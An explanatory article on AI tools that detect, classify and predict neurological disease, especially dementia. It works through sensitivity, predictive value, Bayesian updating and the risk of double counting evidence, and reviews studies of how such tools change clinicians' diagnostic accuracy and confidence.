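# How AI predictions of neurological disease change clinicians' diagnostic judgement and awareness

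## AI predictions of neurological disease and how clinicians diagnose

Neurology deals with diseases of the brain, spinal cord, nerves and muscles, such as stroke, dementia and Parkinson's disease. Hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) programs in this field. They learn patterns from large numbers of earlier cases and apply them to a new patient's scan, test scores or written history. Some mark a suspected bleed on a brain scan within minutes, while others estimate whether a person with memory problems will develop dementia. Most are decision support tools, which supply a prediction, flag or suggestion and leave the decision to a clinician.

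Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review covering medicine as a whole, that a laboratory analyser gives a doctor a number to interpret, whereas an AI tool gives something close to an interpretation. Sánchez concludes that an accurate model does not guarantee more accurate doctors, and that researchers have to measure the doctors' accuracy directly. Diagnosis has plenty of room to improve, as one estimate in the review puts diagnostic error in US outpatient care at about 5%, or some 12 million adults a year.

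### How clinicians reach a neurological diagnosis

A hypothetical patient, a 71-year-old retired bookkeeper, comes to a memory clinic with her husband. She says she is a little forgetful, but he says she has paid the same bill twice and got lost driving home from their daughter's house. His account matters because people with failing memory may not remember their lapses. The neurologist asks when the trouble began, whether it has worsened steadily or in steps, how she sleeps, what medicines she takes and whether her mood has been low. The neurologist then examines her walking, eye movements, reflexes and muscle tone, and gives her short cognitive tests such as the Mini-Mental State Examination, a set of questions on orientation, memory and language. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows the structure of her brain and any shrinkage. If Alzheimer's disease is a possibility, the clinic may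 also look for biomarkers, measurable biological signs of a disease. That typically means a spinal fluid sample or a positron emission tomography (PET) scan, which uses a radioactive tracer, according to Alzheimer's News Today's *BrainSee test is now FDA-approved to predict Alzheimer's dementia*.

Within minutes, before all this is done, the neurologist has several possible diagnoses in mind: Alzheimer's disease, depression, a drug side effect, a series of small strokes. Each one guides the next question. In the usual account of this process, which Sánchez summarises, experts move between recognising patterns quickly and testing hypotheses slowly. To recognise patterns, clinicians draw on "illness scripts", their mental summaries of who gets a disease, what causes it and how it presents. The script for dementia with Lewy bodies includes visual hallucinations and stiffness. So if the husband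 mentions that his wife talks to children who are not there, the neurologist considers that disease more likely and checks her arms again for stiffness.

Working memory holds only about four items at once, which limits how many hypotheses anyone can weigh under time pressure. Sánchez finds little support for the common view that fast thinking is to blame for diagnostic errors and that clinicians should slow down. Gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic failure as cognitive biases do, and training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results.

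The evidence clinicians weigh is often poor. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for neurologists* (Au Yeung, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the history and examination as depending heavily on the examiner's skill. It cites a study of 46 patients with localised damage in one half of the brain, in which the neurological examination correctly identified only 61%. Findings this variable are of little use to a machine learning model, so most current tools that use the clinical assessment at all rely on standardised scales instead. A husband's story about the drive home, for example, may strongly influence the neurologist but never enter the software. When the tool and the neurologist disagree, they may be working from different evidence, and the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong.

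Diagnostic judgement is the weighing of history, examination and tests to reach a diagnosis and a degree of confidence in it. Diagnostic awareness comes first and covers which patients and possible diseases a clinician notices and considers. A family doctor who attributes a patient's double payment to age, for example, has made no judgement about dementia. "Awareness" can also mean awareness of influence, which is knowing that an earlier letter, a colleague's remark or a risk score has changed one's own view. A neurologist may think of Alzheimer's disease because of a risk score and still be unable to tell how much of the resulting confidence came from the score and how much from the patient.

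### From first complaints to dementia

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Imaging Dementia* (Aljuhani, Ashraf and Edison, 2024) sets out the stages clinicians usually use to describe cognitive decline. In subjective cognitive decline (SCD), a person reports worsening memory or thinking but performs normally on tests. In mild cognitive impairment (MCI), tests show a deficit, usually in memory first, but the person still manages daily life independently. In dementia, the impairment interferes with that independence. For example, someone who scores below what their age and schooling would predict but still runs a household has MCI, which is called amnestic MCI if memory is the main problem.

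These labels do not identify a cause. Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia in people over 65, followed by vascular dementia, which results from damaged blood vessels, and Lewy body dementia. Amnestic MCI can progress to dementia, stabilise or improve (MedImaging International, *AI algorithm processes MRI and cognitive scores to predict progression*, 2024).

Alzheimer's disease starts well before the first complaint. According to the most widely accepted hypothesis, a protein called amyloid-beta accumulates in the brain and triggers changes in a second protein, tau, followed by loss of brain tissue and then dementia. Early prediction is conceivable because a person can have the disease for many years without symptoms. Aljuhani and colleagues describe a deep learning model (one built on many-layered neural networks) that researchers applied to PET scans of 1,002 patients.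 The model identified patients with Alzheimer's disease an average of 75.8 months, or more than six years, before their final diagnosis. The study was exploratory, and the reviewers want larger, prospective tests before anyone recommends the model for clinics.

The same slow course can keep the correct diagnosis uncertain for years. *How AI Could Help Doctors Diagnose the Right Dementia* (Spichak, 2026) reports that early symptoms overlap and that doctors often mistake dementia with Lewy bodies for Alzheimer's disease. Most people who develop dementia also have a mixture of abnormal proteins in the brain. Spichak describes an MRI algorithm from the University of Florida that separated Lewy body dementia from Alzheimer's disease 99% of the time, but the Lewy body patients in that study had all tested negative for amyloid, and many patients in ordinary practice would test positive. The Florida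 team could check its algorithm against brain tissue after death in only 13 participants. For most patients, the "true" diagnosis in a study is what a group of clinicians concluded at a later visit, and an AI tool trained on such conclusions can reproduce their mistakes.

### Four kinds of output

Machine learning researchers call nearly any output a "prediction", including a statement about a scan just taken. This usage causes problems in a clinic because current tools are designed to answer four different questions.

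Detecting a finding is the narrowest task. Suppose the bookkeeper falls, hits her head and has a computed tomography (CT) scan, a quick X-ray scan in slices. Singapore General Hospital uses software called iScreen to check such scans for bleeding inside the skull. *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans* (Yap, 2026) reports that iScreen labels a suspicious scan "ICH positive" (for intracranial haemorrhage) and texts the neuroradiologist and the attending doctor. The label does not explain why she fell. Other scans get no reading. The analysis takes about six minutes, whereas a radiologist's report on an urgent case takes 30 minutes to an hour.

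Stroke detection tools show clinicians more information. Au Yeung and colleagues describe a 65-year-old man who arrived at 3 a.m. with right-sided weakness and difficulty speaking. Within ten seconds of the scan, the software sent the stroke neurologist's phone a report showing a blocked large artery, no early damage and 40 millilitres of brain tissue that treatment might still save. The neurologist reviewed the report and images, gave a clot-dissolving drug, and then discussed with a distant specialist centre whether to transfer him to have the clot removed.

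Classifying a present disease means assigning a patient who is already ill to one of several diagnoses. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised neuropacs, a tool that does this using a type of MRI that follows the movement of water through brain tissue. It gives the neurologist or neuroradiologist a classification report to help distinguish Parkinson's disease from two rarer diseases that resemble it, multiple system atrophy and progressive supranuclear palsy. The order from the FDA (2026) requires clinicians to first rule out every other cause of the symptoms, such as Lewy body dementia or a drug reaction. The tool has no category for these other causes, so only the clinician can recognise a patient who has one of them.

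BrainSee, which the FDA authorised in January 2024, is a risk prediction tool for patients like the bookkeeper, who has amnestic MCI and wants to know whether dementia will follow. Her doctor enters her age, sex and cognitive scores on a web portal and uploads an MRI scan. The software returns a score between 0 and 100. A score above 50 means her data look more like those of earlier patients who progressed to Alzheimer's dementia within five years, and a score below 50 means they look more like those of patients who did not. Near 50, they resemble both. Because the score measures similarity, 80 does not mean an 80% chance of dementia, though it is easy to read it that way. The FDA summary reproduced on Innolitics' *BrainSee* page reports that, when 15 physicians tried the software in the manufacturer's usability test, there were three errors in which a user misunderstood either the output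 or which patients the software was meant for. In Alzforum's *FDA Approves BrainSee, AI Software That Purportedly Predicts AD*, the neurologist Nick Fox wonders how much of the score depends on shrinkage of the hippocampus, a structure central to memory. This shrinkage is routinely measured and has long been known to predict decline.

Last, a tool can suggest diagnoses. The most prominent example in the United States is OpenEvidence, a search and question-answering service for health professionals. A doctor types in a question, such as "what else could explain memory loss and poor sleep at 71?", and receives a written answer that summarises published research and links to the studies. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* reports that doctors use it to double-check diagnoses, among other things. The answer can remind a doctor of a disease they had forgotten,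 but it is harder to audit than a flag on a scan because its quality depends on what the doctor typed.

### What the accuracy figures mean

The BrainSee validation study shows how the standard measures work. All 198 patients had amnestic MCI at the start, and the investigators knew from existing records which of them had progressed to Alzheimer's dementia within five years.

| | Score above 50 | Score below 50 | Total |
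|---|---|---|---|
| Progressed to dementia | 86 | 32 | 118 |
| Did not progress | 3 | 77 | 80 |
| Total | 89 | 109 | 198 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 86 of 118 (73%). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 77 of 80 (96%). Both are calculated from known outcomes, but a neurologist who sees a score of 70 does not yet know the patient's outcome. The positive predictive value is more useful at that point. It is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the disease, here 86 of 89 (97%).

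The 97% figure applies to this group of patients, six in ten of whom progressed. In groups where fewer patients progress, the positive predictive value is lower even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The investigators excluded another 209 patients who met the entry criteria but had no defined outcome, mostly because they lacked five years of follow-up, so the patients studied were more clear-cut cases than those a clinic sees. Nine in ten of the remaining patients were white, and the FDA has required a further study in more diverse patients.

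People easily confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. Yap gives iScreen's sensitivity as 93.1%, from 3,475 scans, and explains this as meaning that 6.9% of flagged cases were false alarms. That describes a positive predictive value of 93.1%; a sensitivity of 93.1% would mean that the software missed 6.9% of bleeds. It is unclear which the hospital measured, and a doctor looking at an unmarked scan would want to know. The hospital performs about 50 head CT scans a day, and a tenth of them show bleeding, so if 93.1% is the sensitivity, the software would leave a scan with a bleed unmarked about once every three days.

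A tool that gives probabilities is well calibrated if they match how often the disease occurs. For example, about 30% of patients given a 30% risk should develop the disease. A tool can rank patients in the right order and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it doubles every patient's estimated risk. BrainSee's similarity score is not a probability, so a doctor cannot read a calibrated risk directly from it.

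### What is in use in 2026

In routine care, AI is most widely used for detection. Every hospital service in England that regularly admits stroke patients has had AI decision support since the summer of 2024, according to NHS England's *'Life-changing' AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025). At hospitals that used one such product, Brainomix 360 Stroke, the share of stroke patients who had a clot removed rose from 2.3% to 4.6%, compared with a rise from 1.6% to 2.6% at other hospitals. These figures come from an observational study, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap. The study tracked treatment and recovery, not the quality of diagnosis.

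Question-answering tools have spread faster still, and with less oversight. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users of OpenEvidence in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that 13.9% of queries concerned diagnosis. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, the company supplied the data and three of its employees co-authored the study. Ruprecht (2026) reports in *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots* that some doctors also use chatbots their hospitals have not approved. The FDA is still consulting on how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

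Surveys suggest that only a minority of physicians use AI for diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 17% of US physicians reported using AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, while 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care. TechTarget's *Survey* describes a poll by the physicians' network Doximity in which neurologists reported the highest overall AI use of any specialty, at 64%, but literature searches and dictated notes were prominent uses in that poll too.

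Tools that classify or forecast brain disease are less established. Spichak reports that the Mayo Clinic uses its own program, StateViewer, to help distinguish 14 causes of dementia from PET scans, and was still working to bring it to market in August 2026. The Florida algorithm for Lewy body dementia and a blood test based on 15 proteins remain research projects. BrainSee and neuropacs have FDA authorisation, which allows them to be sold but does not show that clinicians use them. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) gives the same caution and counts 1,614 authorisations of AI devices up to June 2026. The FDA's neurology panel led the review of 73 of them, and most of the recent growth in that panel's authorisations came from surgical navigation, robotic guidance, and software for reading brain-wave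 and sleep recordings.

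## How far a risk score should change a diagnosis

A neurologist whose patients develop dementia less often than those in the BrainSee study can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely dementia is after a high score. The rule combines the probability of disease before a result (the pretest probability) with the strength of the result to give the probability afterwards (the post-test probability). Researchers also use it to judge whether a clinician changed their estimate of the probability too much, too little or in the wrong direction.

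### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. The rule is then a single multiplication:

post-test odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

A test result's likelihood ratio is its frequency in people with the disease divided by its frequency in people without it. This equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity) for a positive result, and (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity for a negative result. A ratio of 1 does not change the probability of disease.

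*Predicting Dementia With Routine Care EMR Data* (Ben Miled, Haas and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts dementia from the prescriptions, diagnoses and doctors' notes in patients' health records. For predictions made a year ahead, its published sensitivity is 76% and its specificity is 80%. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.76 / 0.20 = 3.8, and a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.3.

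Suppose that 12.4% of a family doctor's older patients have dementia. The pretest odds are 0.124 / 0.876, or about 0.14. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3.8 gives odds of 0.54, which is a probability of 35%. After a negative result, the probability is about 4%. Counting patients gives the same answer for a positive result. Of 1,000 patients, 124 have dementia, and the model flags 94 of them. It also flags 175 of the 876 who don't have it, so 94 of the 269 flagged patients, or 35%, have dementia. After a flag, the doctor should consider dementia nearly three times as likely as before, but still less likely than not.

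In a memory clinic where half the patients have the disease, the same flag means about 79%.

| Probability before the result | After a positive flag | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 12.4% | 35% | 4% |
| 40% | 72% | 17% |
| 50% | 79% | 23% |

These figures are illustrative. *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12.4% of older patients at clinics working without the model received a new diagnosis within a year. The table uses that yearly rate in place of prevalence, and its other starting points are invented. It gives every flag the same weight, although a score far above the cutoff is stronger evidence than one just over it.

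### Double counting

A neurologist reviews a patient's memory test results and an MRI that shows some brain shrinkage, and estimates a 40% probability of Alzheimer's disease. A tool built on the same MRI and test scores then returns a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 3.8. Multiplying the neurologist's odds by 3.8 gives a probability of about 72%.

That multiplication is valid only if the tool's result is independent of the evidence behind the 40%. This means that among people who have the disease, those with a suspicious scan are no more likely than the others to get a positive flag, and the same holds among people who do not have it. A tool that reads the scan cannot meet this condition. If it extracts only information that the neurologist had already taken into account, the probability should stay at 40%, because raising it to 72% counts the shrinkage twice.

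Most real cases fall between these extremes, because a person and an AI can get different information from the same data. For example, software may measure the hippocampus more precisely than a person can by eye. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) treat the overlap as a share, from 0 when all the AI's evidence is new to the person to 1 when none of it is. They use the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into addition and allows the evidence to be divided into shares. If half the flag's evidence on this scale were new to the neurologist, the correct multiplier would be the square root of 3.8, about 1.95, and the bookkeeper's probability would rise to about 57%.

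In practice, a risk score can overlap heavily with what the doctor already knows. A doctor who orders BrainSee already has all the data it uses, and one who has also measured the hippocampus should change their diagnosis even less in response to the score. A neurologist who has never seen ten years of the patient's prescriptions may learn more from the health-record model, even though it is a weaker test.

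In theory, double counting can do enough harm to outweigh the information a tool adds. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a decision-maker, such as a diagnosing physician, who treats the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. With little overlap between the two, the advice helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. With high overlap, either the person or the AI would do better alone. Kong and colleagues add that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. For someone who trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap, this becomes possible once they already know more than half of the AI's evidence. Some distrust then helps, because the person gives less weight to the evidence they count twice.

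### What radiologists did with AI probabilities

The most direct evidence on whether clinicians make this mistake comes from chest radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read X-rays drawn from 324 past patients and use a slider to give a probability for each finding. The radiologists worked with or without the AI's probabilities, which were based only on the X-ray, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer, so "accuracy" here means agreement with experts.

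The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own readings would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing the AI's probabilities cut the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but it did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, by comparison, reduced their error by 4%.

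The average stayed flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better when the AI gave a finding a very low probability and worse when it gave a mid-range one. Someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly cannot expect to do worse with extra information, so the losses suggest that radiologists made errors in combining the AI's prediction with their own assessment.

To identify the errors, Agarwal and colleagues turned to the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases with and without the AI, and fitted an equation to their estimates:

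log of post-test odds = b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + d × log of the odds from the radiologist's own reading

For a perfect reasoner, both weights equal 1 and the AI's likelihood ratio accounts for what the radiologist already knows. The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, with a likelihood ratio calculated as if the two readings were independent. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and didn't allow for the overlap between its reading and their own.

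These errors pull in opposite directions in the bookkeeper's case. With the radiologists' weights, a clinician at 40% who sees a positive flag with a ratio of 3.8 ends at about 50%. That is far too low if the flag is wholly new evidence, which would justify 72%, and too high if the flag adds nothing. An observer who saw only the move from 40% to 50% could not tell whether the clinician had relied on the tool too much or too little. (The weights describe radiologists reading chest films, and a neurologist's may differ.)

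Underweighting the AI's predictions would only have made them less useful, but ignoring their overlap with what the radiologist has already seen can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 20% of patients and the AI gives a probability of 40%. Taken alone, that looks like evidence for the condition. But if the radiologist has already seen a shadow that usually gets a score of 70%, then 40% is lower than expected and should lower the estimate. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, where correct reasoning would have lowered them. In 22.5% of the readings, an update that ignored the overlap would have gone in the opposite direction from the correct one. In those readings, the AI increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average error of 0.22 across the experiment.

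This happened even though the researchers told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray and required them to answer comprehension questions correctly before starting. The researchers conclude that most cases are best left to the AI alone or the radiologist alone, unless training can correct the errors.

The conclusion about double counting depends on a fitted model, which assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reported without the AI reflect all the information in the film that the radiologist and the AI both used. The poor results with middling AI scores do not depend on that assumption, and they persisted under several other definitions of the correct answer. Radiologists' behaviour also varied a good deal, and 48% of them did better with the AI.

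Kong and colleagues found a similar weight in a very different group, 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. These people gave the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have. Their accuracy still rose by 21 percentage points, which fits the theory, because what they knew overlapped fairly little with what the chatbot supplied.

### Estimating the starting probability

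Applying Bayes' rule requires a pretest probability, and clinicians' estimates of it are often far off. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care, using clinical scenarios, none of which was neurological. About half of the respondents were still in residency training.

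One scenario described a 35-year-old smoker with fever, cough and reduced breath sounds. The typical respondent put the probability of pneumonia at 80%, rising to 95% after a positive chest X-ray. The research evidence supports 25–42% before the X-ray and 46–65% after it. Most of this error came from the initial estimate. A positive X-ray has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 according to the evidence, and correctly applying that ratio to a starting estimate of 80% gives 91%.

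The respondents also misjudged the results of other tests. They put the risk of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50%, compared with 3–9% in the evidence. After a positive exercise stress test, they raised their estimates of heart disease as if the test's likelihood ratio were 21, when the true figure is below 3.

Another survey question supplied all the numbers. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. Respondents had to give the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease. Their median answer was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, since testing 1,000 people produces one true positive and about 50 false ones. Respondents apparently mistook the specificity for the positive predictive value.

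The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* describes interviews with 414 family doctors in Istanbul, who overestimated the probability of disease in all six scenarios. A clinician who overestimates this probability before seeing a positive flag will still overestimate it afterwards, even if they weigh the flag perfectly.

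A tool may also help clinicians more when their confidence matches their accuracy. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from the radiology experiment using 15 findings instead of the main two. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of calibration. The difference was small and correlational, and it lost statistical significance in several of Martin's alternative analyses.

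### When the published figures do not fit the patient

Some tools give a probability instead of a flag. If the tool is well calibrated for the clinic's own patients, that probability already accounts for how common the disease is among them. A doctor who lowers a calibrated 35% because dementia is uncommon therefore counts the low prevalence twice. If the tool is calibrated for a different population, its probabilities may be wrong for the clinic's patients.

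Ben Miled and colleagues trained their model on equal numbers of people who did and did not develop dementia, a common way to stop a model from just predicting the more frequent outcome. But a probability that is correct for that group is much too high for ordinary primary care. A patient record that corresponds to a 79% risk in the balanced group corresponds to a 35% risk where the prevalence is 12.4%. Someone has to rescale the output before a doctor can read it as the patient's risk.

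Recalibrating a model on new data does not remove the error entirely. *Uncalibrated AI Risk False Confidence in Alzheimer Detection* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in which researchers used a model to detect Alzheimer's disease from handwriting. After they retrained the calibrated model for a second data set, its predicted probabilities still differed from the observed frequencies by about 13 percentage points on average.

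Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between populations, which changes the likelihood ratio. The 76% and 80% for the health-record model apply only to patients whose records came from a single institution. The institution was among the strongest predictors, perhaps because it reflected how complete the records were. Hospitals elsewhere cannot rely on that predictor. When the researchers removed it and tested the model on patients from all institutions, sensitivity fell to 74% and specificity to 73%. This lowers the likelihood ratio of a positive flag from 3.8 to 2.7, and the 35% in the worked example to 28%.

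Ben Miled and colleagues excluded everyone with MCI, so their figures measure how well the model separates people who will develop dementia from people without a recorded impairment. The bookkeeper has MCI. A model may well flag many patients like her who never progress, and the published specificity doesn't show how many.

In use, the model separated patients less sharply than its published figures imply. Boustani and colleagues report that, in one arm of their trial, 24.0% of flagged patients and 11.3% of unflagged patients received a diagnosis within a year. At the same overall rate of diagnosis, the published sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80% would have produced about 42% and 5%. The comparison is rough because the clinics used a higher cutoff than the published one, the trial counted new diagnoses of MCI as well as dementia, and many people with dementia never receive a diagnosis.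 For each of these reasons, a doctor also could not have applied the 42% implied by the original paper to an individual patient.

### Whether clinicians need numbers at all

One participant told Morgan and colleagues that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine". This is largely true of current practice. The researchers cite earlier work on diagnosis in primary care, in which only about 10% of practitioners went on to reason with probabilities after recognising a pattern.

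There is also a reasonable case that clinicians need not calculate the adjustment. Reliable pretest probabilities are hard to find for many conditions, and multiplying a guess by a likelihood ratio from another population gives an answer that looks more exact than it is. Experienced clinicians sometimes get the adjustment right without calculation. In the survey, the typical change in respondents' estimates matched the published likelihood ratios after a positive or negative urine culture and after a negative chest X-ray. A neurologist who has watched thousands of patients walk may likewise judge the significance of a slight shuffle better than they could from any published figure.

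The objection fails where treatment depends on how likely the disease is, because clinicians can act on a wrong probability without ever stating it. After a positive stress test, 78% of respondents would have treated the patient for heart disease, although her probability of having it, based on the evidence, was 11% or lower. After a negative chest X-ray, 72.5% would still have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia. Bayes' rule is a standard for the clinician's final judgement, however they reach it, and does not require calculation at the bedside.

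A rough version of the rule is often enough. A family doctor who knows that most flagged patients do not have dementia can treat a flag as a reason to investigate, without remembering whether 28% or 35% of them have it. Software could do the multiplication for a clinic that knew its own prevalence. It could not correct for overlap in the same way, because the overlap depends on what the neurologist had already inferred from the scan, the memory test and the husband's account when estimating 40%.

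## What happens to diagnoses and confidence when clinicians see a prediction

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment moved their estimates towards the AI's probabilities without becoming more accurate on average. Neurology has a handful of comparable studies, mostly about dementia. Researchers usually record a clinician's judgement without the tool and again with it, then check both against a later diagnosis or a more informative scan.

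### Accuracy, confidence and threshold

Suppose a neurologist expects the bookkeeper's MCI to stay stable and then sees a tool's output. The neurologist may switch to forecasting dementia. If such switches are right more often than wrong across many patients, accuracy has improved. The neurologist may instead keep the forecast and feel surer of it, which changes only confidence. Or the tool may shift the neurologist's threshold, which is how much evidence they want before forecasting dementia for any patient. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

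Clinicians can reduce false alarms without any new information by diagnosing disease less readily, so a fall in false alarms does not prove that a tool has helped. Researchers have to report sensitivity and specificity together. If one rises while the other holds steady, clinicians are better at distinguishing patients who have the disease from those who do not, but if the other falls, they may only have exchanged one kind of mistake for another. The percentage of correct diagnoses can stay almost the same when this happens.

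Confidence affects what a clinician does next. A neurologist who is 60% sure that a patient has Alzheimer's disease may order a spinal fluid test that they might skip if they were 90% sure. Extra confidence is useful if clinicians gain it mainly in the cases they get right.

### A test in four memory clinics

The most detailed study in neurology predates the current generation of AI. Between March 2015 and June 2016, four European memory clinics enrolled patients to test PredictND, a decision support tool that compares a patient's results with those of earlier patients. In *Impact of a clinical decision support tool on prediction of progression*, Bruun, Frederiksen and colleagues (2019) followed 429 of these patients, 230 with subjective cognitive decline (SCD) and 199 with mild cognitive impairment (MCI).

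PredictND calculates a disease state index between 0 and 1. Its developers trained it on people with Alzheimer's disease and on controls. The software takes each of the patient's results in turn, treats it as a cutoff, and looks up the errors this cutoff would produce in the training data:

fitness = missed cases / (missed cases + false alarms)

In a hypothetical training set of 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 100 controls, 40 of the people with the disease scored better than the bookkeeper on the memory test, and 10 controls scored worse. Using her score as the cutoff would miss those 40 people and wrongly flag those 10 controls. Her fitness value for memory is therefore 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.8, so her score looks more like disease than health.

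The software then weights each result by its relevance, defined as sensitivity + specificity − 1. A test that separates the two groups perfectly has a relevance of 1, and a useless one has a relevance of 0. The index is the weighted average:

index = sum of (relevance × fitness) / sum of relevance

If memory has a relevance of 0.6, and the volume of her hippocampus has a fitness of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.4, her index is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. (The relevances add up to 1, so the division changes nothing.) The real tool can use many more results, including spinal fluid markers and genetic tests, and works when some are missing. It displays the results as a tree of boxes, with larger boxes for results that count for more. Red boxes show results that resemble Alzheimer's disease, and blue boxes show results that resemble the controls. Like BrainSee's score, the index measures resemblance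 and is not a probability.

Eight clinicians took part. For each patient, a clinician reviewed all the information the clinic had, forecast the diagnosis at follow-up, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The same clinician later repeated the forecast with the same information plus the tool. Patients returned after 12 months, and those without dementia returned again later, so follow-up averaged 1.7 years. The clinicians who made the follow-up diagnoses did not know the forecasts. By follow-up, 84 patients had progressed from subjective cognitive decline to mild cognitive impairment or dementia, or from mild cognitive impairment to dementia.

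The clinicians changed their forecast for 56 patients. For 29 the change was right, and for 27 it was wrong. Accuracy went from 76% to 77%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 3.0 percentage points to a gain of 3.9, which excludes a large benefit across the whole group. The published rates can be turned back into numbers of patients:

| | Missed progression (of 84) | False alarms (of 345) | Correct (of 429) |
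|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician without the tool | 28 | 73 | 328 (76%) |
| Clinician with the tool | 34 | 65 | 330 (77%) |
| Tool alone, cutoff 0.5 | 31 | 60 | 338 (79%) |
| Forecasting "stable" for everyone | 84 | 0 | 345 (80%) |

With the tool, clinicians predicted decline slightly less often. Their sensitivity fell from 0.67 to 0.60 and their specificity rose from 0.79 to 0.81. The additional missed cases were all patients with mild cognitive impairment (MCI). Predicting no change for every patient would have given the best accuracy in the table, but it would have missed everyone who declined.

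The index was more useful at its extremes. In 203 patients it was at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. For these patients, clinicians made 21 errors without the tool (90% accuracy) and 15 with it (93%), whereas the tool alone made 8 (96%). The tool's advantage over unaided clinicians was statistically significant, but the clinicians' own improvement was not. Bruun and colleagues conclude that clinicians could have trusted the extreme values more, and too little trust is also a problem with other tools. Only 18 of the 203 patients progressed, so most of the benefit came from avoiding false alarms.

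Among the other 226 patients, the number of correct forecasts fell from 146 to 142. The drop could easily be chance, but the small gain seen at the extremes did not appear in this middle group. The chest radiologists also did worst with middling AI scores.

### How much the PredictND study can prove

Every clinician judged the patient first without the tool and then with it, and no comparison group reviewed the same file twice without it. A second look alone can change a forecast, because the clinician notices an overlooked test result or has had time to think. The 56 changes therefore combine the effects of the tool and of reconsidering, and it is impossible to tell how many of the good or bad changes the tool caused.

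The delay between the two judgements adds to the uncertainty. Bruun and colleagues wanted the second judgement within 30 days of the first, so that the clinician would still remember the patient. The median delay was 28 days, but a quarter of the second judgements came 123 days or more after the first, and at least a quarter came on the same day. A clinician who repeats the judgement on the same day may stick to the first one, which would hide an effect of the tool. After four months, the clinician may have forgotten how the patient seemed in person.

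Follow-up was also short for diseases that develop over many years. One patient, a 76-year-old woman with MCI, had an index of 0.51. Her clinician predicted that she would remain stable without the tool's output, but predicted Alzheimer's dementia with it. She still had MCI at 24 months, so the revised prediction counted as wrong in the study. She was diagnosed with Alzheimer's dementia at three years, after the project had ended. More cases like hers would make the clinicians' use of the tool look worse than it was, but longer follow-up could equally show that some predictions of stability were wrong.

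Two co-authors held shares in Combinostics, which owned patents related to the method and later sold the tool as cNeuro. Both had helped develop it, and one interpreted the data. Their financial interest is a reason for caution about the paper's emphasis on increased confidence as a benefit. It gives little reason to doubt the finding that accuracy did not change, because that result was bad for the product.

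### Surer, but not more often right

In the PredictND study, clinicians' average confidence rose by 4 points out of 100. It rose by 5 points when the assisted forecast was correct and by 2 when it was wrong, though the 2-point rise was not statistically significant. Bruun and colleagues also asked clinicians to rate their confidence in words. This rating rose by one level, for example from moderate to high, for 106 patients, and 78% of the forecasts for those patients were correct.

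Overall, 77% of assisted forecasts were correct. Confidence rose by one level in 25% of the correct forecasts and 23% of the incorrect ones, so a neurologist who felt surer could infer almost nothing from that about whether the forecast was right.

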